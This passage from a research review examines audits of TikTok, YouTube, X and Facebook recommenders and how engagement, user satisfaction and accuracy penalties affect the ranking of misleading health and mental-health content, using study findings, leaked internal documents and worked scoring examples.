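The clearest recent evidence that a feed responds to health viewing comes from *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, January 2026). The researchers opened 30 TikTok accounts. On the first day, they used half to search for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half to search for help, with phrases such as "depression help". They then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day on each account for a week. On ten accounts they spent an extra 25 seconds on every mental health video, on ten they spent longer on all other videos, and on ten they spent the same few seconds on every video. They didn't like any videos or tap "not interested".

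Mental health videos grew to about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11% to 13% for accounts that skipped them and 16% to 20% for indifferent accounts. Lingering for 25 seconds was enough to produce this increase, without any likes. The opening search had little effect on the share of mental health videos, but it influenced which kinds appeared. Among the accounts that lingered, those whose opening search asked for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose search expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. Every group received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

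Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on recommendations even if the user then avoids the subject. Their study can't quite establish this because it included no accounts that never searched. They define mental health content broadly enough to include emotional distress and coping in general, which might make up 11% of a new TikTok account's feed even without a search. The harm labels are also rough. An AI model assigned them, and it scored 65% against a human's labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms. "Potentially harmful" is also much broader than "misleading". It included misinformation, but its largest subtypes were relentless cheerfulness and self-diagnosis.

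Another team tried to steer TikTok on purpose. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed software that would learn by trial and error which actions bring a chosen kind of video to the feed. It gives every video a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the topic and another for how sad it is. After each action, it receives a reward based on the next video:

reward = 1 − d/√2

Here d is the distance between that video's two scores and the target's. If the target is a sad video about mental health, at (1, 1), a cheerful cat video at (0, 0) gets a reward of 0 and a sad cat video at (0, 1) gets about 0.29. Over thousands of videos, the software should learn to choose the actions that raise the reward.

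Running through thousands of videos was impractical on TikTok, partly because it limits accounts it takes for bots, so the eight live experiments involved no learning. In seven, the software liked every video that matched the target and skipped the rest. In the eighth, the control, it only scrolled. When the target was sad mental health content, the account had seen twice as many such videos as the control after 125 videos. It then stopped liking anything, and by the end of the run it had seen three times as many. Targeting sad videos on any subject had no clear effect. TikTok seems to detect a video's subject more readily than its mood, which fits the results for the distressed and help-seeking accounts.

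Le and colleagues used one account per experiment, and recommendations vary a lot between identical accounts, so the exact ratios mean little. Their total of sad videos would also include some that are neither harmful nor misleading, such as a person describing their grief honestly.

### How quickly the findings age

Recommenders change all the time, so an audit describes a platform only as it was when tested. Mosnar and colleagues spent five months trying to repeat earlier audits of what drives TikTok's recommendations. Those audits did not concern health, but they tested the signals that the health audits rely on. One set of published code was incomplete and another was no longer available. TikTok's page layout changed during the work, and the platform banned 20 of the test accounts during or after the experiments.

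Some of the main findings had reversed. The earlier studies found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, and that watching more than three quarters of a video added little. In 2025, watching had the most influence, and playing a video four times had a marked effect. The share of videos that matched an account's interests was still roughly the same, at about 36%, compared with 30% to 50% in the earlier studies.

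It is hard to say how much of this comes from changes at TikTok, because Mosnar and colleagues also had to replace outdated topics and correct what they saw as errors in the original designs, including accounts that watched the videos of interest for less time than the others. The results also depended on the measure. Moving an account to another country changed its feed almost completely by a strict count of shared hashtags, but much less by a looser count.

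They also asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts and found that the viewing histories were nearly complete, but most of the likes and follows made through the website were missing. Other audits that relied on liking videos in a web browser may therefore have sent TikTok no signal. This problem does not affect the mental health audit of January 2026, which used only watching time, or AutoLike, which uses the phone app. Pecher and colleagues used the website, but their accounts also watched the matching videos in full.

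The 2021 health figures for YouTube and Amazon describe those systems as they were then. The general pattern, that watching content on a subject leads to more recommendations about it, has appeared on three platforms over several years and is much safer to rely on than any single percentage.

### Hosting, returning and amplifying

A platform hosts misleading health content if users could find it there, and returns that content if it shows it to people who search for it or already watch it. A platform amplifies the content if its ranking shows people more of it than they would otherwise have seen, so whether a platform amplifies it depends on what the ranking is compared with.

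The wording of a TikTok search can greatly change how much health misinformation it returns. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had 30 accounts search TikTok about breast cancer in May 2026 and collected 9,020 results. When the searches used medical terms, 6% to 7% of the results about cancer contained possible misinformation. The rate rose to 54% when the searches reflected an interest in alternative medicine or a distrust of doctors, and to 93% for "natural ways to reduce breast lump". Searches for other patients' stories had the lowest rate, 3% to 4%, so everyday language did not explain the higher rates.

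An AI model labelled each video from a single screenshot, and the researchers checked only 50 of its labels by hand, but labelling errors could hardly produce a gap that wide. Much of the gap arose because TikTok returned what the user asked for, but those results could still mislead a woman who has just found a lump and hopes to avoid a biopsy. Even a search for "evidence-based breast cancer recovery" returned 55 cancer videos of which 15 contained possible misinformation.

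Feeds are harder to judge because the result depends on the baseline. On YouTube, a history of anti-vaccine videos raised the misleading share of recommendations from 2% to 13%, which is amplification compared with a new account. But everything those accounts had watched was misleading, so the recommendations were much less misleading than their own viewing. A person with that history might see less misinformation by following YouTube's recommendations than by choosing videos themselves.

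The best evidence of amplification in the stronger sense comes from tests of Amazon in 2021, which used accounts with no history and many neutral searches. In at least one sort order, a search for "vaccine" scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that every result promotes misinformation. But nobody compared the results with Amazon's whole stock, which may have held many more anti-vaccine books than books rebutting them.

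Audits of today's video feeds found that TikTok quickly gives people more of a health subject they linger on, including harmful videos as well as helpful ones. Its feed showed almost no vaccine misinformation to people who sought it out. The audits don't show that TikTok or YouTube now pushes misleading health advice at people who have shown no interest in the subject, and they leave out Instagram and YouTube Shorts. A stronger test would give a scripted account a real person's viewing history, let it follow the recommendations, and compare the result with what that person went on to watch.

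Even a low percentage of misleading recommendations could reach many users, or reach the same user often. In the political audit by Haroon and colleagues, videos from extremist, conspiratorial and similar channels never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet about a third of the 100,000 accounts received at least one. If misleading health videos made up 1% of a feed, someone who watched 40 videos a day would see about 12 of them a month.

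## Are people satisfied with what they engage with?

Audits that use scripted accounts can't show whether people want what is in their feeds, because the accounts have no preferences. Platforms mostly infer this from engagement, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Watching a video takes time, whereas anyone can tell a survey that they prefer documentaries without watching one. Economists have usually trusted choices over survey answers because the answers often fail to predict behavior and people may say what they think researchers hope to hear.

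Engagement also gives a ranker something specific to predict. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of X write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred. A company may want to keep those users entertained, but that aim is too broad to determine which post comes next, whereas a ranker can order posts by predicted likes or replies. Feeds built this way hold people's attention. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active US users either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement.

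If engagement measures what people want, they should also say they want the posts an engagement-based feed picks for them. The studies testing this used posts on X and political news, so their results apply to health only by analogy.

### What X users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension they installed collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, answering yes, no or indifferent.

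Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the standard deviation can't exceed 1, so the gain equals at most six answers in a hundred moving up one step. For political tweets, the algorithm did worse than the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, according to Twitter's internal experiments, but it barely increased how much they wanted what they saw.

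The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't select among tweets from the accounts a user follows. Anger probably explains part of the difference between use and approval. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.27). They also made readers slightly more anxious (0.12), but slightly happier too (0.12).

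Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They took the ten tweets each user had rated most favourably, out of the roughly twenty that user had judged, and broke ties at random. This feed had more happiness than the algorithm's and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political camps. However, nearly all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

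Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce the views they already hold. Tweets from people's political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets Twitter's algorithm showed them, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. By analogy, a parent who already distrusts vaccines might well ask for more posts that share that distrust.

The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more tweets from their own side. Nobody used either simulated feed, so it isn't known whether people would have enjoyed them or come back to them.

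### Values and replies

A person's opinion of a single tweet may depend on their mood, so another approach is to compare feeds with what people care about in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026) did this for 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024. The participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition, achievement and personal security. An AI model rated how strongly posts in their feeds expressed each value. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

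People followed accounts whose posts broadly reflected their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, X's algorithm favoured ones whose values had a slight negative correlation with the person's own, at −0.15. It promoted posts that expressed obedience to rules, security in society and tradition, and demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability. The amplification figures seem to come from one statistical model fitted to everyone's posts. If so, they compare each person's values with X's general tendency rather than with the ranking that person received.

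To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did during the next 24 hours.

| Average correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table supports this claim only for Democrats' replies, if at all.

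Replies counted for far more than likes in Twitter's 2023 formula, so a few angry replies could plausibly bring a user more posts to argue with. The evidence for this is thin. The analysis rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of those would have been replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. They ran a second study as a check, which again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

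The study also doesn't measure satisfaction directly. Someone can value tradition highly without wanting to read about it on X, and someone who cares about public health may choose to argue with people who don't.

### Young adults and unreliable news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is the study closest to the health problem because it concerns the reliability of sources. The 20 participants, Americans aged 18 to 24, first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. Some posts came from sources that a rating company considers reliable, and others from sources it doesn't.

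Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but in the one-minute feed they engaged with high- and low-quality sources about equally. We can't tell from this how common this gap between how they gave coins and what they engaged with is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who didn't show it. The tasks also encouraged the gap, since one told people to be quick and the other asked them to imagine an ideal.

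In interviews, the participants then built a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement, and found that they resembled it even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants tended to put reliable sources near the top, and most found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement-based feed, which one called a "war zone".

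These feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement-based one, and Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. Milli and colleagues' result suggests that it may. The results may differ because the young adults were choosing posts for someone else, from a deliberately balanced set. People may find it easier to recommend opposing views to a stranger than to read them.

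Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, because they thought a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing controversial, attention-grabbing posts.

### How platforms measure satisfaction

Besides measuring engagement, companies put short surveys under some posts, with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?", and offer buttons for seeing less of something. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer such surveys and use the predictions in ranking.

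Prediction is necessary because few people answer surveys. The platform asks a small sample of users about videos they have just watched, then trains a model to estimate how any user would answer about any video. It can add that estimate to the engagement score from earlier:

S = E + w × q

Here E is the weighted sum of predicted reactions, q is the estimated probability that the user would call the video worth their time, and w is the weight the company gives to that answer. Suppose a video with a frightening list of symptoms has an E of 0.70 and a q of 0.30, while a physiotherapist's video of calm advice about back pain has an E of 0.50 and a q of 0.60. Without the survey term, the symptom video ranks first. The physiotherapist's video ranks first if w is above two thirds. With w at 1, for example, it scores 1.10 and the symptom video scores 1.00.

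The estimates will be least reliable for videos with the fewest answers, which probably include those about rare illnesses. People who answer may also differ from those who scroll past. Kim and colleagues also note that people can't rate everything they see, and that ratings of single posts are hard to generalise. Someone might find each of ten videos about cancer worthwhile and still not want to see all ten in one evening.

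Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, takes longer to measure. A company gives two large groups of users different rankings and counts how many in each group are still active weeks or months later. The experts at the workshop agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can improve retention, so satisfaction and revenue don't always conflict. But retention reflects the whole feed, so a company can't tell from it which video made someone stay or leave. People also return out of habit, even when they wish they could stop.

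Most platforms still rank content mainly by engagement, according to Milli and colleagues, partly because there is much more engagement data to learn from. Advertising also gives companies a reason to keep people watching, whether or not they later say it was worthwhile.

### Asking people to design their own feeds

A platform could instead let users describe the feed they want, though this is hard to do well without help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe in writing a feed they would like. An AI model then interviewed half of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post good or bad. The other half got written advice on what to consider and revised their descriptions on their own. An AI system used posts from the social network Bluesky to build one feed from each person's first description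 and another from their second, and participants compared the two side by side.

Of those who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. The interview also raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Some of those who preferred the feed from their first description found the interview feed repetitive, because fewer posts fitted their more precise descriptions. Written advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the revised feed and 28% the original.

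These gains are useful, but they are measured against people's own unaided descriptions, so they don't show that anyone would prefer such a feed to TikTok's. The interview also seems to have made people more critical, since those interviewed rated the original feed lower than people who had only received written advice.

Some of the interviewer's questions would suit health content well. One person wanted medical research, and the interviewer asked whether to avoid sensational claims of a "breakthrough" or "cure" and misleadingly selected anecdotes. Another participant had at first asked only for unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, that person's instructions favoured calm health posts that explained a finding, mentioned its limits and linked to the source, and they gave misinformation a score of zero. Those instructions express the user's wishes well, but the AI system that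 rates the posts still has to identify the misinformation.

Ranking by chosen values asks less of the user. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 values as Epstein and colleagues. An AI model gives each post a score vⱼ from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses value j, and the user sets a weight wⱼ between −1 and 1 for each value:

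S = Σ wⱼvⱼ

If a user sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for wealth would get a total of 5. A post with the two scores reversed would get −1.

In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified which contained more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves. According to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, recognition fell from 72.6% when one value was active to 61.5% when several were. The order of the resulting feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (rank correlation 0.06).

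These figures show that the weights have a noticeable effect, but they don't show whether people like the result. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become echo chambers, though he suspects many people would choose some variety if they stopped to think about it.

Scoring health posts on values also doesn't separate true claims from false ones. A post warning that a vaccine harms children and a post urging parents to vaccinate their children against measles might both score 6 for caring and 5 for personal security. Whatever weights the user chose for those two values, they would not rank one post above the other.

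### Why satisfaction can't vouch for health advice

Surveys, interviews and value weights all rely on the user's own judgement. For a comedy clip this works, since whether a viewer enjoyed the clip is most of what there is to know. Health advice is different, for reasons that can be set out as an argument:

1. A satisfaction rating records a viewer's own judgement of a video, usually soon after watching it.
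2. That judgement is good evidence that the video benefited the viewer only if the viewer can tell whether it did.
3. With much health advice, the viewer can't tell, either at the time or later.
4. So for much health advice, a high rating is weak evidence of benefit, and a low rating is weak evidence of harm.

The argument depends mostly on whether viewers really can't tell if health advice worked. Suppose the woman with the sore back from the first section tries the diet that is meant to heal slipped discs. Most back pain of this kind eases within a few weeks whatever people do. She feels better, credits the diet, and would give the video five stars if anyone asked. To learn that the diet did nothing, she would need to know how her back would have felt without it.

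Harm can be just as hard to notice. A woman who skips a mammogram because a video called screening a fraud will probably feel fine for years, since most women who miss one screening don't have breast cancer. If she does develop it, she may never learn whether the appointment would have caught it earlier. A cancer patient who hopes that apricot seeds will work may resent a video that correctly warns they can cause cyanide poisoning, even if the warning saves her life. Medical treatment is a standard example of what economists call a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

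Viewers can judge some benefits, though. They know whether an explanation was clear, whether a stretch hurt, and whether hearing from someone with the same illness made them feel less alone. Satisfaction is good evidence about those things, but much weaker evidence about whether a treatment works. A platform that ignored satisfaction would probably show people accurate videos they couldn't follow.

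The experts at the platform workshop also agreed that survey answers typically correlate with integrity metrics, the companies' measures of harmful or rule-breaking content. This gives some reason to think that using satisfaction surveys helps keep bad material out of feeds. But viewers can recognise spam or abuse, so the correlation across all content could be high even if the surveys missed false cures entirely.

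Adding satisfaction to the ranking could even make the problem worse. Suppose the diet video has an engagement score of 0.65 and an 80% chance of a favourable survey answer, because it is friendly and hopeful. Ranked by engagement alone, it comes second to the frightening list of symptoms. With the survey weight at 1, it scores 1.45 and, although it is false, ranks above both the symptom video, which viewers regret watching, and the physiotherapist's video.

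One can reply that people want accurate health information and would choose it if asked. Decent evidence supports this. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 20 participants said an ideal news feed should be trustworthy or accurate, and the review by Kbaier, Kane and colleagues found that users want trustworthy health information. If the woman with the sore back knew that the diet didn't work, she would presumably not want the video. On this view, a platform that demotes it is giving her what she wants.

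The reply refutes the simple version of the trade-off, in which people prefer pleasant falsehoods and a platform must either indulge or overrule them, but it doesn't help a platform find the false videos. The two young adults who wanted a trustworthy feed couldn't recognise reliable sources and still chose badly. A platform can justify using accuracy ratings if people say they want accurate health advice, but it can't get those ratings by asking whether a video was worth their time.

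A narrower conflict therefore remains between how satisfied people are with individual videos and how well the feed meets their own wish for accuracy. If the platform replaces the diet video with the physiotherapist's, the chance of a favourable answer falls from 80% to 60%, and the woman never learns that it spared her the diet video. The platform records a loss of satisfaction even if she had asked for this kind of feed. None of the studies here measured satisfaction with accurate and misleading health videos, so the real loss could be much smaller than in this invented case, or zero.

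The reply is also weaker for people who distrust the source of the accuracy rating. A parent who thinks health authorities are wrong about vaccines may sincerely ask for accurate information and mean information that contradicts official advice. That parent hasn't agreed to a feed that follows official advice, so a platform can't cite their stated preference to justify one.

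## Can ranking demote misleading health content without driving users away?

Users' own ratings can't show a platform which health videos mislead, so it needs a separate estimate of accuracy and a rule for weighing that against satisfaction. The simplest rule works by re-ranking, a second pass that reorders the recommender's list to serve an added aim:

S = u − λm

Here u is the satisfaction the system predicts for this user, m is the estimated probability that the video misleads, and λ (lambda) is the weight the company gives to avoiding misleading people. With λ at 0.3, the company will give up as much as 0.03 of predicted satisfaction to lower m by ten percentage points. Three invented videos about back pain show the effect.

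| Invented video | Predicted satisfaction, u | Probability of misleading, m | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle remedy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Patient's story | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Doctor's explainer | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.635 |

The remedy video ranks first when λ is 0, but the order reverses when λ is 0.3. The top-ranked video then has a predicted satisfaction of 0.65 instead of 0.80, and a 5% chance of being misleading instead of 70%. When λ is between about 0.22 and 0.25, the patient's story ranks first, which reduces predicted satisfaction less but leaves a 25% chance of misleading the viewer.

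Demotion lowers a video's place in the ranking without removing it, so its effect depends on how far people scroll. Someone who watches all three videos still sees the remedy. But a real feed has hundreds of candidates, and a video that drops fifty places will probably never reach the viewer. Demotion is attractive because it can do this while leaving the video available to people who search for it.

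The alternative is a hard limit, which excludes every video whose m is above a set level and ranks the rest by satisfaction. A limit of 0.5 removes the remedy and puts the patient's story first, while a limit of 0.2 leaves only the explainer. The hard limit and the penalty differ most on falsehoods that users find highly satisfying. With the penalty at λ = 0.3, a false cure with a u of 0.95 and an m of 0.95 would score 0.665 and beat the explainer, but either limit would exclude it. However, a limit of 0.5 keeps a video with an estimated m of 0.49 and excludes one at 0.51, and no estimate of m is that precise. Li and Gao's threshold gate is a softer limit, but it acts on predicted replies and doesn't estimate accuracy. A platform could use both rules, excluding near-certain falsehoods and applying the penalty to the rest.

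Neither rule accounts for how much harm a video could do. A 70% chance of recommending a useless stretch matters less than a 10% chance of recommending apricot seeds to a cancer patient. Multiplying m by a severity score would fix this, but someone would also have to supply that score.

### Why a good classifier still flags many sound videos

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 health videos are misleading, and that a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) correctly labels 90% of the misleading videos and 90% of the sound ones. It would flag 90 misleading videos, but also 90 of the 900 sound ones, so half of its 180 flags would be wrong.

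For a flagged video, m should therefore be 0.5, even though the classifier is right 90% of the time. At λ = 0.3, the correct deduction from the video's score is 0.15. A company that set m to 0.9 would deduct 0.27 from the scores of all flagged videos, including those of the half that aren't misleading.

The problem gets worse as misleading videos get rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 mislead, the same classifier flags 9 of them along with 99 sound ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to leave about 99% of the sound videos unflagged. This proportion of misleading videos is realistic. When YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer harmful falsehoods, such as phony miracle cures, it expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site.

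### Claims, sources and patterns of sharing

The most direct way to estimate m is to judge what a video claims. YouTube has people rate videos for inaccuracy, deception and potential harm, uses doctors for health content, and trains a classifier to apply their judgements to every video on the site. This targets the right thing, but adapts slowly when medical opinion changes. The Integrity Institute's *Health Misinformation* cites COVID-19 as a case where the consensus moved quickly. It also notes that anti-vaccine campaigners often present their claims as personal medical experience, which platform rules commonly exempt. The patient's story in the example has an m of 0.25 because a sincere account of getting better can still mislead.

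Rating sources takes much less work, because one rating covers everything a channel publishes, and it works fairly well on average. *Assessment of Reliability and Validity of Celiac Disease–Related YouTube Videos* compared 85 videos and gave those from health professionals a median of 4 on a reliability scale, against 2 for the others, many of which came from patients. But professionals also make poorly supported claims. HealthDay's *Most Doctor-Made YouTube Health Videos Lack Strong Proof, Study Finds* (2026) covers a study of 309 popular videos about cancer and diabetes, all by health professionals. Fewer than one in five had high-quality evidence, about two thirds had weak evidence or none, and the videos with weaker evidence often drew more viewers. A claim without strong evidence can still be true, so these figures don't measure how many of the videos mislead. Still, a platform probably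 shouldn't set m to zero just because the speaker is a doctor.

A platform can also look only at how a post spreads, regardless of what it claims or who made it. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, includes two such measures. One slows the spread of posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and the other demotes posts that have already been through at least two reshares. Facebook's staff argued that such measures help where the company has few fact-checkers and weak classifiers, and are easier to defend because nobody has to judge individual posts. The staff had found that in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, these measures caught more of the potentially dangerous content than any other method.

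But accurate posts can spread in the same way. A hospital's warning about a contaminated medicine might also spread quickly through long chains of reshares. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, called the company's emergency measures around the 2020 US election "blunt instruments" and acknowledged that they had limited plenty of normal content. Signals based on resharing would probably also catch less misleading content on TikTok, where most of a video's audience comes from the recommender.

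### Facebook's experience

Leaks have made Facebook the best-documented case of a company demoting health misinformation and weighing the tradeoffs. In January 2018 it began ranking its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, describes the internal point system. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. A significant comment was therefore worth 30 times as many points as a like, close to the 27 to 1 ratio Twitter used for replies in 2023. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

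Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more from it, because research had linked passive viewing to worse well-being. According to the documents, Facebook was also motivated by a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had gone down, the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

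Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula favoured divisive posts and "fad/junky science". He had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own researchers reached a similar conclusion, finding that misinformation was unusually common among reshared posts.

They traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a prediction of how much sharing and commenting a post would attract along a chain of reshares. Posts with higher predictions were ranked higher. A frightening vaccine story could appear high in someone's feed because strangers further down the chain were likely to argue about it.

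In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of this prediction for health posts and for civic posts, meaning those about politics and social issues. Early tests had found that this helped reduce the spread of false content, though Hagey and Horwitz do not say by how much. The method is still instructive because Facebook only had to identify which posts were about health, which is far easier than identifying which were false. Accurate health posts lost the same boost, but the change would have affected them less if they depended less on long chains of reshares.

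Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the newspaper that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

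Another set of experiments shows the trade-off more directly. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a classifier to predict their answers. When Facebook strongly demoted the "bad" posts, they became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. In the formula, this amounts to lowering λ until use no longer fell.

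Facebook disputes the motives that the newspapers inferred. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the *Journal* of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and denied that Facebook systematically ignores inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that make them worse than doing nothing. He also pointed out that vaccine hesitancy among Facebook's US users had fallen by about 50% since January 2021.

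Clegg is right that a company has to weigh such costs. But he doesn't mention the downstream prediction or explain which costs counted against extending the change. Zuckerberg's reported condition would have ruled out any improvement in accuracy that materially reduced engagement. The fall in hesitancy is weak evidence either way, because it happened during a national vaccination campaign.

Independent evidence on Facebook's handling of vaccine misinformation is discouraging. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, examined the period when the company began a policy of removing it. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but overall engagement with such content did not fall. The company also removed some pro-vaccine content, and the anti-vaccine content became more misleading. The study mostly evaluates removal,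 so it doesn't contradict the early ranking tests, but it does show that a measure can work on the posts it targets without reducing the audience for the subject.

### Comparisons on stored data and in simulation

Outside researchers usually can't change a platform's ranking, so some run recommendation algorithms on stored data instead. In *Misinformation in video recommendations*, Hornig, Pera and Scholtes (2024) compared more than a dozen algorithms on 15,070 YouTube videos that scripted accounts had collected on five subjects, including vaccines. The researchers measured how well each algorithm's top ten recommendations matched viewing data they had held back. Separately, they scored the recommendations for misinformation from −1 to 1, as Tomlein and colleagues did, where lower is better.

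The most accurate algorithms also did well on misinformation, where lower scores are better. Some of them recommend what similar users watched, and others recommend videos similar to those a user has already watched. Two of the best scored below −0.15, while several inaccurate ones scored no lower than −0.05, much like random recommendations. Recommending the most popular videos to everyone also beat some more complex methods on misinformation, but it was poor at predicting what users would watch.

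These data show no conflict between predicting what accounts watch and avoiding misinformation. But they contained twice as many debunking videos as misleading ones, and an algorithm trained on the habits of committed anti-vaccine viewers might well promote misinformation. Most of the videos were labelled by a classifier that was about 83% accurate, and since only 1.3% were labelled misleading, some of those labels were probably wrong. The test also measured how well the algorithms reproduced the behaviour of scripted accounts, which can't be satisfied or stop using the site.

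Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, simulated users who do respond. Each has an emotional intensity between 0 and 1, which shifts with what friends and the recommender show them. The recommender is supposed to match its users' intensity, because the model assumes that people engage with content that suits their mood, but it also pays a penalty for emotional content. If x̄ is the users' average intensity and ρ is the strength of the penalty, the best intensity r to recommend at each step in the simplest version is

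r = x̄ / (1 + ρ)

Without a penalty, the recommender matches the average intensity. With the penalty, ρ, set to 2.5, it aims for content less than a third as intense. In a simulated network of 100 users, that setting cut the share of false items by about 76%. Engagement fell as the penalty rose, then levelled off at a ρ of around 3. In a second network, with five ordinary users and one stubborn extremist, the typical user's engagement hardly changed.

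The method never checks whether statements are true. It works because the false statements in the test data were more emotional than the true ones, averaging 0.54 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. At higher penalties it began to do slightly worse, probably because calm false statements got through. This weakness matters for health content because the rule would favor a friendly video claiming that a diet heals slipped discs over a patient's honest account of a frightening diagnosis.

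### What happens to real users

Most of the published field experiments reduced toxic posts (rude, hostile or hateful ones). None demoted misleading health content, so they are evidence about it only by analogy. Both kinds of content can hold attention without doing the viewer any good.

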